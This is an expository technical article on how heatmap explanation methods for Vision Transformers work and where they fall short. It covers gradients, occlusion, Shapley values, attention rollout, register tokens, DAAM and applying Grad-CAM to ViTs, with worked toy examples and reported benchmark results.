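# Heatmap explanations of Vision Transformers from the model's own computation

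## What a Vision Transformer computes and what a heatmap claims

A Vision Transformer (ViT) is a neural network that classifies images with the transformer, an architecture first built for text. It cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector called a patch token. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information between the tokens. The network then uses the result to compute a score for every class. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design and found that, given enough training data, it matched or beat convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the older architecture that slides small filters across the image.

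A heatmap explanation assigns each patch or pixel a number, called its relevance, and shows these numbers as colours over the image. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani et al., 2026) gives the example of a clinician who must know whether a model detected a real lesion or a scan artifact. Some methods calculate relevance by altering the image and recording how the output changes. Internal methods calculate it from the network's attention weights, activations and gradients, so judging their heatmaps requires knowing what those quantities do in the network.

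### From pixels to class scores

Take a colour photograph of 224×224 pixels and ViT-Base, the smallest of the three models that Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained, with 86 million parameters. Patches of 16×16 pixels give a grid of 14×14, or 196 patches. Each patch holds 16·16·3 = 768 numbers. The network multiplies this list by a learned matrix $E$ to get the patch token, which in ViT-Base also has 768 entries. It then puts one more learned vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence and adds a learned position vector to each of the 197 tokens:

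$$z_0 = [x_{\text{class}};\; x^1E;\; x^2E;\; \dots;\; x^{196}E] + E_{\text{pos}}$$

Without $E_{\text{pos}}$ the network would treat the image as an unordered bag of patches.

Twelve blocks of identical form follow. Each has an attention step and a step that works on every token separately:

$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

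MSA stands for multi-head self-attention, LN for LayerNorm and MLP for multilayer perceptron. A head is one of 12 copies of the attention operation that run side by side in a block, each with its own learned matrices. Every head computes three shorter vectors, of 64 entries, from each token $z_i$ (after LayerNorm):

$$q_i = z_iW_Q, \qquad k_i = z_iW_K, \qquad v_i = z_iW_V$$

The query $q_i$ and the key $k_j$ serve only to decide how much token $i$ takes from token $j$. The value $v_j$ is the content that token $j$ passes on. The head compares each query with each key and converts the results into attention weights:

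$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{64})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{64})}$$

This conversion, called the softmax, makes every weight positive and every row of $A$ sum to 1. For example, raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's output for token $i$ is the weighted average $\sum_j A_{ij}v_j$. A final learned matrix combines the outputs of the 12 heads into one vector of 768 entries per token. For one photograph, the whole network computes 144 attention matrices of 197×197 entries, or roughly 5.6 million attention weights.

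The "+ $z_{\ell-1}$" and "+ $z'_\ell$" in the block equations are skip connections, which add each step's input to its result. After block 12, a token is therefore its original embedding plus 24 updates, two from each block. Attention weights contain no information about this direct path.

LayerNorm rescales each token before each step:

$$\mathrm{LN}(z) = g\odot\frac{z-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + b$$

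Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the token's own 768 entries, $g$ and $b$ are learned, $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Doubling a token leaves the output practically unchanged, which causes problems for methods that pass relevance backward.

The MLP takes each token by itself, expands it to 3,072 entries, bends the result with a smooth curve called GELU, and contracts it to 768 again:

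$$\mathrm{MLP}(z) = \mathrm{GELU}(zW_1+b_1)\,W_2+b_2$$

GELU multiplies a number by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below it, which leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and shrinks negative ones toward zero. The MLP and LayerNorm process each token separately, so information moves between patches only through attention.

Finally, the network normalizes the class token once more to get a vector $y$, and computes a logit $f_c = w_c\cdot y + b_c$ for each class $c$. ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 classes. A softmax converts the logits to probabilities. Methods that divide a score among patches usually start from the logit, because the probability of "dog" also rises when the logit for "wolf" falls.

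Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads attend to most of the image even in the lowest layers, and that most heads attend widely in the second half of the network. The token at grid position 57 in block 12 therefore carries information from all over the image. A method that reads a late layer and colours position 57 accordingly assumes that this token still mostly represents its own patch. They also found that averaging the final patch tokens works about as well as using a class token, once the learning rate is adjusted. Some ViTs therefore have no class token, and methods that read the class token's row of an attention matrix cannot be applied to them.

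### What a gradient measures

The gradient of a logit is the list of its partial derivatives $\partial f_c/\partial x_i$, one for each of the 150,528 input numbers of a 224×224 colour image. Each derivative is the rate at which the logit changes as that number changes and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation, also used to train the network, computes all of them in a single pass from the output back to the input. The same pass also gives the derivative of the logit with respect to every token and every attention weight.

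For a change $\delta$ to the image,

$$f_c(x+\delta) \approx f_c(x) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_i}\,\delta_i$$

The approximation leaves out the squares of the changes and the products of changes to different pixels. These terms are negligible when $\delta$ is tiny, but not when a patch is blacked out, because that changes up to 768 numbers at once by large amounts. A derivative can also be zero even when a feature matters a great deal. If the feature has already pushed the score as high as it can, slightly more or less of it doesn't change the score, but removing it would. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026), a review of one large family of heatmap methods, lists this saturation among the standing weaknesses of gradients, which measure "local sensitivity, not necessarily causal contribution".

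### Where the model looked, what the score is sensitive to, how the score divides

The numbers behind heatmaps can support at least three different statements, but people read most heatmaps as pictures of what mattered.

A map of attention weights shows "where the model looked" only in the sense that it shows which tokens each token drew information from. The network computes attention before any class score, so the map is the same whether one wants to explain the score for "dog" or for "cat". The map also omits what information the tokens passed on. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, call it myopic to reduce an attention head to query-key products and ignore the values and every other layer.

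Gradients show how sensitive a model's output is to each input. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) describes the common version, which scores each input by the squared derivative of the output with respect to that input. These scores add up to the squared length of the gradient, which measures how fast the output varies, rather than to the output itself. The paper gives the example of a car detector, for which the method answers "what makes this image more/less a car?" rather than "what makes this image a car?"

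Answering the latter question requires dividing the logit among the patches, so that each patch $i$ receives a share $R_i$ and $\sum_i R_i = f_c(x)$. Conservation is the requirement that the shares add up to this same total at every layer, from the output back to the input.

A model small enough to check by hand shows how the three differ. Suppose the class token attends to three patches with fixed weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the logit is the weighted sum of the patches' values. Patch 1 is blank, with input $x_1=0$ and value $x_1$. Patch 2 has input $x_2=2$ and value $4\cdot\min(x_2,1)$, which stops growing at $x_2=1$. Patch 3 has input $x_3=1$ and value $-2x_3$, which is evidence against the class. The logit is $0.6\cdot0+0.3\cdot4+0.1\cdot(-2)=1.0$.

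| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Derivative of the logit | 0.6 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Share of the logit | 0 | 1.2 | −0.2 |

All three rows are correct, even though the blank patch ranks first by attention and sensitivity but contributes nothing. Patch 2 supplies all the evidence for the class but has a derivative of zero.

Montavon and colleagues show that multiplying each derivative by its input splits the output into shares that sum exactly to it if the function is piecewise linear and doubles when the whole input doubles. Networks of simple rectified units without bias terms meet this condition. The toy model doesn't, because it has a ceiling, and its products (0, 0 and −0.2) sum to −0.2 instead of 1.0. A ViT doesn't either, because of its softmax, LayerNorm, GELU and biases. Much of the work on relevance propagation tries to correct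 this mismatch between the sum and the output.

Shares that sum to the right total are not necessarily correct. Suppose two patches show the same dog's face, and the score is 1 if at least one is visible. Shares of 0.5 and 0.5 sum to 1, but so do 0.9 and 0.1, so we need a further principle to choose between them. The total is still worth checking because, as Nishankar and colleagues point out, even a map whose values sum to zero has a well-defined maximum, so it can look right and pass a test of whether it finds the object.

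### Reading the network or probing it from outside

Removing a patch is a more direct way to learn whether it matters. Leave-one-out, also called occlusion, runs the network on the full image, then once for each patch with that patch missing, and records how far the score falls each time. For ViT-Base this takes 1 + 196 = 197 forward passes, while most internal methods need one forward pass and at most one backward pass.

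A network trained on whole images needs a value for every pixel, so one has to define what a "missing" patch is. One can paint the patch grey, blur it or fill it with sampled content. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) uses another option that transformers allow. In every layer, it sets the raw attention scores toward the missing patch to a large negative number before the softmax, which makes the weights on that patch practically zero. Images with missing patches are still unlike ordinary training data, so predictions on them may be unreliable. The paper therefore fine-tunes a copy of the classifier on randomly masked images to match the original's predictions as closely as the visible patches allow. The heatmap then explains the copy, which is a real drawback if the question was about the original.

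Removing patches one at a time also misses anything that appears twice in the image. With the duplicated dog's face, leave-one-out gives both patches a score of zero. The effect is probably strong in ViTs, which tolerate missing patches well. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (Jiang, Khorram and Li, 2022) cites earlier work in which DeiT-S, a small ViT, kept 70% accuracy on ImageNet with half of each image removed at random, while ResNet50, a CNN, fell to 0.1%. Removing one patch out of 196 will often change such a model's output very little.

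Several external methods therefore remove patches in combination. RISE, from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, draws many random masks $M_1,\dots,M_N$ that dim parts of the image $I$, runs the network on each masked copy, and averages the masks with the class scores as weights:

$$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\,N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f(I\odot M_n)\,M_n(\lambda)$$

Masks that switch single pixels on and off can affect a network's predictions in odd ways and would need far more samples, so Petsiuk and colleagues draw coarse masks, enlarge them smoothly and shift them at random. Ignoring the smoothing, a pixel's score is the average prediction over the masks that keep it, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes. An irrelevant pixel therefore scores the average prediction over all masks rather than zero, so only differences within the map are informative.

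LIME also samples altered versions of the image, but it switches whole superpixels (irregular regions of similar colour) on and off and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. That model's coefficients become the heatmap.

Shapley values, from game theory, are the most thorough variant. A patch's value is the change in the prediction when the patch joins a set of other visible patches, averaged over all such sets, with every set size counting equally. The values sum to the difference between the prediction on the full image and on an empty one. Patches that contribute equally get equal credit, so each copy of the duplicated dog's face gets 0.5. With 196 patches there are about $10^{59}$ sets, so the values have to be approximated. KernelSHAP, a standard sampling method, needed more than 100,000 samples to converge on ViTs in tests by Covert and colleagues. They instead trained an explainer,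 a second ViT that estimates all 196 values in one forward pass. It trains without exact Shapley values, by learning to make its scores for any set of visible patches add up to the change in prediction that those patches produce. This method needs a training run for each classifier but much less computation for each image.

External methods are tied directly to the model's behaviour, but they need many passes or a second model. Nishankar and colleagues describe those that perturb the input as the most portable, because they need access only to the output, and the most computationally demanding. They work on any architecture and on models available only through a web service. An internal method needs the weights and intermediate values, and it usually assumes a certain layer structure. Its numbers come from one ordinary run on the unaltered photograph, which takes little enough computation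 to repeat for tens of thousands of images. These numbers may not predict the effect of removing a patch, but experiments can test whether they do.

With either approach, a single heatmap can show that many patches matter but not which of them are sufficient together, because it gives each patch only one number. Jiang and colleagues divided images into 49 squares and searched for minimal sets of squares that, shown alone against a blurred background, brought the network to at least 90% of its original confidence. Over 5,000 ImageNet photographs, they found on average about nine such sets per image for DeiT-S, each of seven or eight squares.

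### The tests that researchers run

Three kinds of test recur in this literature. Masking tests rank the pixels by relevance, remove them step by step and track the model's performance. Chefer and colleagues ran them with ViT-Base on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. Their positive perturbation test masks the most relevant pixels first, so accuracy should fall early if the heatmap is good. Their negative test masks the least relevant pixels first, so accuracy should hold. Each test measures the area under the accuracy curve between 10% and 90% of pixels masked, and a good heatmap scores low on the positive test and high on the negative one. Other papers call the two orders MoRF (most relevant first) and LeRF (least relevant first). In the toy model, ranking patches by their share of the logit removes patch 2 first, and the score falls from 1.0 to −0.2. Ranking them by attention removes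 the blank patch first, which leaves the score unchanged.

Deletion and insertion, which Petsiuk and colleagues proposed, track the class probability instead of accuracy. Deletion replaces the most relevant pixels first with a constant value, so a smaller area under the probability curve is better. Insertion starts from a blurred image and restores the most relevant pixels first, so a larger area is better.

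Segmentation tests compare the heatmap with a hand-drawn outline of the object. Chefer and colleagues used ImageNet-Segmentation, a set of 4,276 images from 445 categories. They counted a pixel as "object" if its relevance exceeded the map's mean. They then reported pixel accuracy, which is the share of pixels classified correctly, and mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the area two regions share by the total area they cover. A third measure, mean average precision (mAP), uses the graded relevance values and needs no threshold.

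The Pointing Game is less demanding because it checks only the most relevant pixel. An image counts as a hit if that pixel lies inside the annotated object or its bounding box, and the score is hits divided by hits plus misses, averaged over the categories. Like the segmentation tests, it measures agreement with a human annotator, so it penalizes a heatmap that correctly shows a classifier recognizing cars by the road beneath them.

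## Attention weights and attention rollout

The simplest internal heatmap uses the class token's row from each attention matrix in the last block. In ViT-Base, each of the 12 heads has one such row, whose 197 weights set how much the class token takes from each token, including itself. To make the map, one averages the 12 rows, drops the class token's weight on itself, arranges the other 196 weights on the 14×14 grid, and enlarges the grid to the size of the image. This takes one forward pass and no gradients.

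However, the row applies to the tokens that enter block 12, which eleven rounds of attention have already mixed. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) found that the attention weights in a small six-layer text model were almost uniform above the third layer, probably because mixing had left the tokens with similar information. They proposed two methods for tracing the weights back to the input, attention rollout and attention flow.

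### Following attention back to the patches

Rollout starts from a simplified block that contains only attention and the skip connection. Let $Z_\ell$ be the matrix whose rows are the tokens after block $\ell$, and $A_\ell$ the attention matrix averaged over heads. Then

$$Z_\ell = Z_{\ell-1} + A_\ell Z_{\ell-1} = (A_\ell + I)\,Z_{\ell-1}$$

where the identity matrix $I$ stands for the skip connection. Each row of $A_\ell + I$ sums to 2, so Abnar and Zuidema divide by 2 and multiply the results across all $L$ blocks:

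$$\hat A_\ell = \tfrac12 A_\ell + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = \hat A_L\,\hat A_{L-1}\cdots\hat A_1$$

The heatmap is the class token's row of $R$ without its first entry. Its values can be read as probabilities in a random walk that starts at the class token in the top block. At each block, the walk stays at its current token with probability 1/2. Otherwise, it moves to a token chosen with the probabilities in the current token's attention row. The rollout value of a patch is the probability that the walk ends at that patch.

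Suppose a model has two layers and three tokens: the class token (CLS), a dog patch and a cat patch. In the lower layer, their attention rows are (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), (0, 0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0, 1). In the upper layer, the CLS row is (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). Averaging with the identity matrix turns the lower rows into (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0, 0.75, 0.25) and (0, 0, 1), and the upper row into (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). The dog patch then receives 0.6·0.3 + 0.1·0.75 = 0.255, and the cat patch receives 0.6·0.1 + 0.1·0.25 + 0.3·1 = 0.385.

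| | CLS | Dog patch | Cat patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper-layer attention alone | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Product without the identity | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| Attention rollout | 0.36 | 0.255 | 0.385 |
| Attention flow | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The cat patch has three times the weight of the dog patch in the upper layer's attention but only one and a half times after rollout, because the lower layer had already mixed information from the dog patch into the class token.

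Attention flow treats the same weights as the capacities of pipes. A patch's score is the largest amount that can flow between it and the top class token without exceeding any pipe's capacity. A single route carries only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, the dog patch can send 0.3 through the lower layer's class position and 0.1 through its own position, so its score is 0.4. The scores no longer sum to 1, because Abnar and Zuidema compute each patch's maximum separately. In deeper networks the routes share pipes, so the calculation needs a maximum-flow algorithm. The number of operations grows as $d^2n^4$ for $d$ layers and $n$ tokens, compared with $dn^2$ for rollout. For ViT-Base, ignoring constant factors, that is about 217 billion operations for flow and 466,000 for rollout, which is probably why comparisons on ViTs usually include rollout and leave out flow.

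Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on text. Their small model predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" marker and recorded how much the prediction changed. Over 2,000 sentences, the rank correlation with this change was 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The advantage over raw attention nearly vanished on DistilBERT, a larger pretrained language model they used to judge sentiment. There, the correlations with input gradients on 100 samples were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. According to *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023), a survey, researchers extended both methods to vision models only later.

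### What the product omits

Like raw attention, rollout gives the same map for every class, so the cat patch gets 0.385 even when the map is used to explain the "dog" score. If the photograph shows both animals and the network predicts "dog", the map is still brightest on the cat.

Rollout also ignores the value vectors. Suppose that, per unit of attention in the upper layer, the dog patch's value vector raises the "dog" logit by 5 and the cat patch's lowers it by 1. The dog patch then contributes 0.2·5 = 1.0 to the logit, and the cat patch contributes 0.6·(−1) = −0.6. Rollout cannot represent the cat patch's negative contribution, because every entry of $R$ is computed by multiplying and adding positive numbers.

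Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, note that rollout also omits the output projections, normalization and the MLP. The MLP can amplify or cancel the update from attention. Rollout also weights attention and the skip connection equally by convention. If a block's attention update is only a tenth as long as the token it is added to, rollout still assigns half of the weight to attention and so exaggerates the mixing between tokens.

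Averaging over heads loses information too. If one head attends only to the dog and another only to the cat, the average gives both animals equal weight, even if the output matrix nearly erases the second head's result. Abnar and Zuidema considered following each head separately, but warned that this wrongly assumes heads in different layers don't exchange information. They suggested keeping a single head separate in the layer of interest and merging the heads in all layers below it.

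A further problem comes from the multiplication itself. Biccari and colleagues measure how different the rows of a rollout matrix are with the Dobrushin coefficient:

$$\kappa(R) = \tfrac12\max_{i,k}\sum_j |R_{ij}-R_{kj}|$$

The coefficient $\kappa$ is 1 if some pair of tokens draws on entirely separate sets of inputs and 0 if all tokens draw on the inputs in the same proportions. Biccari and colleagues show that when $\kappa$ is small, every row is close to the average row, so the class token's heatmap would be almost the same as that of any background patch. The coefficient of a product is at most the product of the layers' coefficients, so the rows tend to become more alike with depth, although they don't have to. They did become more alike in the transformers Biccari and colleagues trained to predict a person's age from blood chemistry, but the paper points out that this convergence alone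 isn't evidence that the model has learned anything. Apart from some of the top variables, the rollout rankings agreed only weakly with those of a standard attribution method. Biccari and colleagues did not test ViTs, but the algebra applies to any attention matrices.

### Attention as evidence of routing

These objections apply to rollout as an explanation of why the class score is high, but it can still be useful for showing where information travelled. Attention is the only operation in a plain ViT that moves information between patches, and the network uses these weights in its forward pass. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) makes this case and calls rollout a closer readout of the model's information routing than gradient-based methods. For example, someone might worry that a classifier of medical scans uses a hospital label printed in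 the corner. If all the chains of attention from that corner to the class token have weights near zero, little of the corner's content can have reached the token, unless the corner's value vectors are unusually long. Large weights would show only that information could have travelled from the corner to the class token.

The dispute over whether attention explains a model's behaviour started in language processing. *There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) summarizes both sides. Critics found that shuffling attention weights often leaves a model's prediction unchanged. Defenders reply that attention may be one explanation of the model's behaviour even if it isn't the only one. The shuffling result is less surprising given the near-uniform attention that Abnar and Zuidema saw in deep layers, because when tokens carry similar content, it matters little which of them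 the class token draws on. The result also means that a sharp attention map can accompany a prediction that doesn't depend on the map's details.

### Background tokens that attract attention

An attention map can mislead readers about locations in the image, even if they treat it only as a record of how the model routes information. In many large ViTs, a few patches of plain sky or wall get much more attention than the object. These patches take up most of the colour scale, so the rest of the map looks dark.

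*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) traced these bright spots to tokens with an unusually large norm (vector length). The paper mainly studied DINOv2, a family of ViTs trained on unlabelled images. In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch tokens had norms below 100, but 2.37% had norms above 150, and these outliers were roughly ten times as long as the others. The outliers appeared around layer 15 of 40, only after a third of training, and mostly on patches that closely resembled their neighbours.

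To test what outliers contain, Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models on single tokens. The models predicted a patch's exact position 41.7% of the time from ordinary tokens but only 22.8% from outliers, and they also reconstructed the patch's pixels less accurately from outliers. Outliers were better for classifying the whole image, with 85.2% accuracy against 10.8% for ordinary tokens on a dataset of car models, though only 69.0% against 65.8% on ImageNet. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network finds patches with redundant content, discards that content, and reuses the tokens to store information about the whole image. So when the class token attends to a patch of sky, it may be collecting information about the rest of the image.

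Their remedy is to add a few learned tokens, called registers, to the input sequence and discard them at the output. The network can then store global information in the registers instead of in the patches. One register was enough to remove the visible spots, but they used four in their main experiments. DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy rose slightly, from 84.3% to 84.8%. Its score with LOST, which uses a model's internal features to find objects without labels, rose from 35.3 to 55.4 on the VOC 2007 photographs. For OpenCLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, the same score fell from 38.8 to 37.1, even though the outliers disappeared. Some newer designs also use registers. *ViT-5* (2026), for example, combines them with relative position embeddings and reports cleaner maps.

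Registers of this kind require training the model again from scratch. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) avoid this by locating the source of the outliers. In OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, the outliers appear right after the MLP of layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons had consistently large activations at the outlier positions. To find such neurons automatically, they average every neuron's activation over the outlier positions in many images and keep the neurons with the highest averages. During the forward pass, they append an extra token of zeros, copy each selected neuron's highest activation into it, and set that neuron to zero everywhere else, which moves the outlier to the extra token. The network depends on having the outliers somewhere, since switching the neurons off entirely lowered OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy by about 20%.

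They could also move the outliers to any patch they chose, which gave the most direct evidence of how an outlier affects its patch. CLIP models often misclassify an object if someone writes the name of another object on it. Moving the outliers onto the writing reduced the success rate of this attack from 50.5% to 7.5%, almost the same as covering the writing in the image (7.6%). An outlier therefore practically deletes its own patch from the computation, yet the patch appears bright in an attention map. Rollout multiplies the same attention matrices, so it has at least part of this error, and it cannot show the cause because it leaves out the MLP.

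Jiang, Dravid and colleagues also scored the class token's last-layer attention maps against object outlines in ImageNet-Segmentation:

| Model | mIoU | Pixel accuracy | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 34.7 | 76.0 | 79.2 |
| OpenCLIP, register added without training | 40.0 | 74.2 | 82.1 |
| DINOv2 | 38.3 | 87.6 | 80.6 |
| DINOv2, register added without training | 38.9 | 87.6 | 81.1 |
| DINOv2, trained registers | 33.9 | 91.4 | 79.0 |

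The gain is clear for OpenCLIP on two of the three measures but small for DINOv2. The maps from DINOv2 with trained registers look much cleaner than the original's, but the model scores lower on mIoU and mAP.

A middle course is to train only a small part of an existing model. *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that runs a frozen copy of the model on shifted and mirrored versions of an image, moves the features back into place, and averages them. The artifacts don't follow the image content when it shifts, so they average out. A second copy with registers then learns to reproduce the clean features, without any labels. This raised the average mIoU of a CLIP model on eight segmentation benchmarks from 32.2 to 41.9. But all three kinds of register change the network. A heatmap from the changed network describes the original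 only to the extent that the two compute their answers in the same way, and similar accuracy doesn't guarantee that.

Checking for tokens with high norms is not enough to rule out artifacts in an attention map. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the original experiments and confirmed that registers clean up the attention maps of the largest DINOv2 model. But in the next smaller model, DINOv2-L, they found patches that dominate the attention map without having a high norm. They also found outliers in small models such as DeiT3-S, contrary to the earlier view that only large models develop them. Chen and colleagues report artifact tokens with unusually low norms.

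Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, argue that high norms are a late symptom of a broader tendency. They measured the similarity between the final class token and each final patch token, and checked whether the most similar patch lay inside the object's bounding box. It did in 42.7% of images for a standard ViT, 41.5% for a ViT with registers and 68.4% for ResNet, a CNN. Masking the most similar patches in the input image barely changed accuracy, even with half the image gone, while masking the least similar patches reduced it sharply. They think that training on image-level labels lets the network spread information about the object into the many background tokens. They measured similarity rather than attention weight, so their results don't test attention maps directly. But reading any late layer patch by patch assumes that each token still represents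 its own patch, and in these models that assumption often fails.

### Filtering the heads and restoring the values

Two methods from 2025 still use attention but try to repair particular omissions. Ayyar and colleagues' Rollout Feature Explanation Method (RFEM) replaces the averaging over heads, so that a head with a flat attention pattern can't obscure a head with a sharp one. It multiplies the attention matrices across layers separately for each head, which gives 12 rollout matrices $\hat A_h$ for ViT-Base. It then sets each entry to 1 if it lies at least $K$ standard deviations above the mean of its matrix, and to 0 otherwise. To produce the final map, RFEM multiplies each filtered matrix by the largest entry of its $\hat A_h$, adds up the 12 results, and takes the class token's row.

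Ayyar and colleagues tested RFEM with insertion and deletion and compared its maps with records of where people looked. On photographs of Mexican buildings, RFEM's correlation with human gaze was 0.450, against 0.410 for rollout. Its insertion score was 0.867 against 0.848, and its deletion score was 0.323 against 0.345, where lower is better. On SALICON, which has more crowded scenes, the insertion and deletion scores differed from rollout's by only 0.001. So the filter clearly makes the maps more like human gaze, but the evidence that it makes them more faithful is weaker. RFEM is almost as fast as rollout, taking 0.012 seconds per image against 0.011. A class-specific version, which also multiplies attention by its gradients, did better on most measures. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, only AttnLRP, a relevance propagation method, beat it in a test that compares deleting the most relevant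 pixels first with deleting the least relevant first.

RFEM has two weaknesses. First, it multiplies heads that have the same number in successive layers, such as head 3 of one layer with head 3 of the next, although the numbering is arbitrary and each layer mixes the heads' outputs. Abnar and Zuidema warned about this mistake. Second, a filter that keeps rare, strong weights will also keep the weights on outlier tokens in the background.

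Liao, Gao and Zhang (2025), in *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer*, bring back the value vectors and the class. In an ordinary block, the class token receives the sum $\sum_j A_{0j}v_j$, which merges the patches' contributions. Their method, DAAM, stores the terms $A_{0j}v_j$ before the network adds them up. It then calculates $C_d$, the derivative of the class logit with respect to entry $d$ of the sum, and gives patch $j$ in block $b$ the score

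$$L_b(j) = \sum_d \max(C_d, 0)\,A_{0j}\,v_{jd}$$

The final map is the sum of these scores over the blocks, and the partial sums show how it builds up. For a photograph of a spider, the map from one small ViT highlighted no part of the animal after block 1, was concentrated on its back by block 6, and extended to two hind legs from block 10.

The derivative passes through the MLP and normalization, so DAAM accounts for them to a first approximation. But it discards negative derivatives before multiplying, so it can give the same score to a patch that raises the logit and one that lowers it. Suppose two patches each have an attention weight of 0.5, and the logit's derivatives for two entries are 2 and −1. A patch with value (1, −3) adds 0.5·(2 + 3) = 2.5 to the logit, and a patch with value (1, 3) adds 0.5·(2 − 3) = −0.5. DAAM gives both a score of 1.0. It also assigns each token's score to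 the token's own grid position in every block, so, unlike rollout, it doesn't try to trace mixed tokens back to their source patches.

Liao and colleagues tested DAAM on ImageNet images that the models classified correctly. For ViT-Base, it scored 57.9% on the negative perturbation test and 14.1% on the positive one, compared with 54.2% and 17.0% for Chefer and colleagues' relevance method. The closest competitor, IIA, accumulates gradients over interpolated versions of the network's internal representations. It scored 57.7% and 15.0% on the same tests and did better than DAAM on deletion, at 12.3% versus 12.9%. DAAM works only in blocks that have a class token. In CaiT, a ViT that adds this token after its first 24 blocks, DAAM can map only the last two blocks.

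## Grad-CAM without a convolutional feature map

DAAM weights a model's features by the gradient of a class logit. Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), a 2017 method for explaining CNNs, popularized this idea. Many researchers now use Grad-CAM on ViTs. But a plain ViT has no exact counterpart of the feature maps that Grad-CAM uses, so researchers must choose a substitute, and different substitutes can give very different heatmaps.

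### How Grad-CAM works in a CNN

A convolutional layer outputs a stack of grids called channels or feature maps. Channel $A^k$ records how strongly one learned filter responds at each location $(u,v)$. Grad-CAM usually takes the channels of the last convolutional layer. It gives each channel a weight for class $c$ by averaging the derivative of the logit over all $Z$ locations. It then adds up the weighted channels and keeps only the positive values:

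$$\alpha_k^c=\frac1Z\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A^k_{uv}},\qquad L^c_{uv}=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k_{uv}\Big)$$

Suppose a layer has four locations and two channels. One channel responds to dogs, with values (4, 1, 0, 0), and the other to cats, with values (0, 1, 0, 4). If their weights for "dog" are 0.5 and −0.25, the weighted sums are 2, 0.25, 0 and −1. Grad-CAM sets negative sums to zero, so the heatmap is (2, 0.25, 0, 0). If the weights for "cat" are −0.25 and 0.5, the heatmap is (0, 0.25, 0, 2); Grad-CAM can therefore give different heatmaps for different classes, unlike rollout.

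For some CNNs, the weighted sum is also an exact division of the logit. ResNet-50, for example, averages each final channel over a 7×7 grid and applies a linear classifier to the averages:

$$f_c=b_c+\sum_k w_k^c\,\frac1Z\sum_{u,v}A^k_{uv}$$

The derivative with respect to channel $k$ is $w_k^c/Z$ at every location, so averaging it over locations loses no information. Before Grad-CAM removes the negative values, the scores of the 49 locations add up to $f_c-b_c$. The original CAM method of 2016 required this structure because it took the weights $w_k^c$ directly from the classifier. As Eshghi and colleagues recount, Grad-CAM replaced those weights with gradients, which made the method usable on ordinary CNN classifiers.

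However, these scores belong to locations in the last feature map, and they can be mapped onto the photograph only if each location still represents its own part of the image. Convolutional networks mostly preserve this correspondence. Each filter combines a small neighbourhood, and the network shrinks the grid in stages, so late channels can respond to something as complex as a dog's face while still preserving roughly where it is. The resolution is low, because each cell of a 7×7 grid covers 32×32 pixels of a 224×224 photograph, and Chefer and colleagues call the enlarged maps coarse for this reason.

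### The zero gradient at the end of a ViT

ViT-Base keeps a finer grid of 14×14 patch tokens through its final layer. One can apply the same formula by treating each of a token's 768 entries as a channel. But attention mixes the tokens from the first block onward, so a token's position is a less reliable guide to where its information came from.

There is also a more basic problem if the classifier uses only the class token. Let $z_{12}^{(0)}$ be the class token after block 12 and $z_{12}^{(j)}$ the token of patch $j$. Then

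$$f_c=w_c\cdot\mathrm{LN}\big(z_{12}^{(0)}\big)+b_c,\qquad \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial z_{12}^{(j)}}=0\quad\text{for }j=1,\dots,196$$

Changing a patch token at this point cannot change the logit, so every channel weight is zero and the heatmap is blank. The same is true just before the MLP of block 12, because the MLP processes each token separately. Patch tokens can last affect the logit in the attention step of block 12, where the class token uses their keys and values. The block computes those keys and values from the output of its first LayerNorm, so the patch tokens in that output are the latest ones with a non-zero gradient.

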